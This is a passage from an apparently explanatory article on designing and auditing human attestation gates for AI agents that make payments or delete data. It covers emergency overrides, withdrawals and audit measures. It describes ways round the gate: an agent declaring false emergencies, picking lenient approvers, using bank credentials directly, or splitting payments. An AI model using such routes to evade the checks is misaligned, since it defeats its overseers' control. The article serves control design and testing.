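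A company should save the request and also repeat its checks after approval, because conditions can change in the meantime. The system in *Faramesh* (2026) records the approval and then runs its full check again before releasing the action, so a payment limit that someone lowered while the request was waiting still applies.

The gate may also be unable to finish its checks, for example because the service that lists withdrawn approvals is down. Schrock's August revision gives this result its own name, "indeterminate", and says it must never count as a pass. The executor also shouldn't retry blindly, since an earlier attempt may already have gone through.

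Refusing by default stops only the agent. Someone with authority to pay the supplier can still do so by hand, under the company's ordinary controls.

If Chen is on holiday, the request should go to a deputy the company named in advance. The deputy signs with their own name and key. Schrock recommends no more than two links in a chain of deputies, each with its own signature. Auditors should look closely at what deputies sign, because a fraudster who knows Chen's holiday dates may wait until someone less familiar with the supplier is signing.

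### Emergency overrides

Schrock's draft has no emergency procedure, so a company has to write its own. Suppose an agent finds software encrypting the company's files at 3 a.m. and proposes disconnecting a live server, which normally needs an attestation from the head of operations, who doesn't answer. An override could work like this:

1. A duty manager on a short list signs a statement of the action, the emergency and why it can't wait.
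2. The gate allows that one action for ten minutes and records it as an override, not as an attestation.
3. The gate immediately notifies the head of operations and a second manager.
4. By the end of the next working day, someone who took no part decides whether the emergency was real and whether to reverse the action.

The agent must not be able to start an emergency override, or it could describe any delay as an emergency. The company should also mostly limit overrides to actions it can reverse, such as disconnecting a server. Reviewing a wire transfer afterward won't recover the money, and a fraudster would mark an invoice "urgent" to trigger an override.

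### Withdrawal before execution

Suppose Chen signs at 17:24:40, and the supplier calls at 17:24:50 to say the account is wrong. Chen needs a way to withdraw the approval before the treasury system releases the wire at 17:25:02.

In Schrock's draft, a fully approved request can end only in execution or expiry, with no "withdrawn" outcome. But the August revision requires the checking software to refuse a revoked approval. The company's policy therefore has to make the treasury system check for a withdrawal each time. The system should do this in the same step that marks the approval as used, or a withdrawal could arrive between the two. If Chen's withdrawal comes too late to cancel the payment, the company should ask the bank to recall it.

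### Testing the gate

An auditor should first try to get past the gate, using harmless actions or a test account. The August revision lists cases that the checking software must handle, and several make good tests:

- present an approval for one action with a different action
- use an approval that has expired or that the approver has withdrawn
- send a valid approval to the wrong system
- combine signatures from two separate attempts
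- let the agent choose its own approvers

The executor should refuse every one. The auditor should also give a tester the agent's credentials and ask them to make the same change without using the gate. Schrock reports 27 test cases for the new pre-execution check, but they come from the same project as the software, so passing them is weaker evidence than an outsider's failed attempt to break in.

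### Testing the people

Mondaq's *Governing AI That Acts, Part 2* dismisses memos telling people to "review carefully" as theatre. It argues that doubting any one result feels irrational when a system is right 99.7% of the time. It recommends random sampling, adversarial audits and defined procedures for stopping the system. Each way of measuring whether attesters check can mislead.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
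|---|---|---|
| Time taken to sign | Signatures that came too fast for the stated checks | The attester may have checked beforehand, or left the request open over lunch |
| Refusal rate | Attesters who approve everything | The agent may make few bad proposals, or the refusals may be mistakes |
| Comparison between attesters | Someone whose decisions differ sharply from colleagues' | That person may get the hardest requests |
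| Planted wrong requests | The share that attesters stop | The requests may be too obvious, or attesters may expect them |
| Attested and executed actions | Details that changed after signing | Both may contain the same wrong account |
| Actions with no attestation | A route around the gate | A record may be missing, or the action may have fallen outside the rule |

Signing times are most useful alongside other records. Chen signed the wire 3 minutes and 35 seconds after the system issued the request, long enough for a quick call but not for a long search through old contracts. If Chen's statement mentions a call at 17:22, the auditor can check the phone log for it. People will learn to wait before clicking if the company sets a minimum signing time instead.

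Auditors can plant wrong requests to help show whether attesters refuse few requests because most are sound or because they don't read them. Suppose attesters handled 500 real requests in a quarter and refused five, all correctly. The auditor also planted 20 wrong requests, and the attesters stopped five of them, or 25%. If they catch real errors at the same rate, about 20 of the 500 real requests were wrong, and about 15 of those went through.

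That estimate is rough because only 20 requests were planted. The true catch rate could plausibly be from 9% to 49%, so about 5 to 50 wrong actions could have gone through. The planted requests also have to resemble real errors. An invoice with a misspelt company name tests whether attesters read the invoice, but not whether they would call the supplier to check a perfect forgery.

Tsipursky suggests a test in which the agent presents a convincing purchase and then quietly alters an important term. A change made before the signature tests the attester's attention. The gate should catch a change made afterwards, whether or not the attester notices it. In either case, the company must set the executor to refuse the planted action, and should tell attesters that it runs such tests, but not when.

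To find actions with no attestation, the auditor must start from the executor's records, such as the bank statement, because the gate's log can't list a payment that never reached the gate. The auditor then looks for an attestation matching each payment the rule covers. Schrock treats a missing receipt as evidence that someone bypassed the control. Finding no missing receipts is reassuring only if the auditor also checks payments just outside the rule, where someone may have split a large wire into smaller ones.

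The auditor should count overrides separately. If 30 of the 40 large wire transfers in a quarter went out under the emergency procedure, every transfer could have a proper record even though most had bypassed the ordinary rule.

### A model rule

The amounts and deadlines in this rule are only examples.

No agent may pay a new or changed account more than $100,000 in a day, or delete live data, without a named person's attestation. The gate chooses an attester who has authority over the money or data and had no part in the request. Attesters hold their own signing keys, and each attestation names the exact action, the facts checked, their sources and an expiry time. The executor refuses an action if the attestation is missing, invalid, already used or withdrawn, or if the relevant system has changed. If nobody answers in time, the agent doesn't act. A listed manager may override the gate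 for one action to prevent greater harm, and someone else reviews the override by the next working day. Each quarter, someone outside the team matches the executor's records to attestations, submits deliberately wrong requests as a test, and reports to a committee that can suspend the agent.

The scope clause relies on facts that the executor can read for itself, so the agent's opinion of the risk doesn't matter. The daily total makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting a payment. For deletions, the company needs a list of its live databases that the agent can't edit.

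The attester clause bars the agent from looking for a lenient approver and the operator from signing on anyone's behalf. It requires only one attester, but a company that wants two should give them different facts to confirm.

The contents clause is brief because the details belong on the form. Requiring a source for each fact prevents attesters from presenting the agent's summary as their own verification.

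The checks clause requires the system that executes the action to verify the attestation first. If the company's bank can't do this, the company should name the payment gateway in the clause instead and withhold the bank password from the agent so that it can't bypass the gateway. The company should then claim only the protection that a check between the agent and the bank can provide.

The exceptions clause limits each override to one action, so that an override used in an emergency at 3 a.m. doesn't let the agent take other actions without attestation until morning. Someone other than the manager who used the override must review it, because that manager has an interest in calling it justified.

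Under the audit clause, auditors start from the executor's records to find actions that bypassed the gate. They give the results to a committee with power over the agent because, as Shi and DiFranzo argue, a log is only evidence. Accountability also requires a body that can question people, judge what they did and demand a correction. If attesters stop only five of 20 planted test requests, the committee can suspend the agent's large payments until the company fixes the cause.
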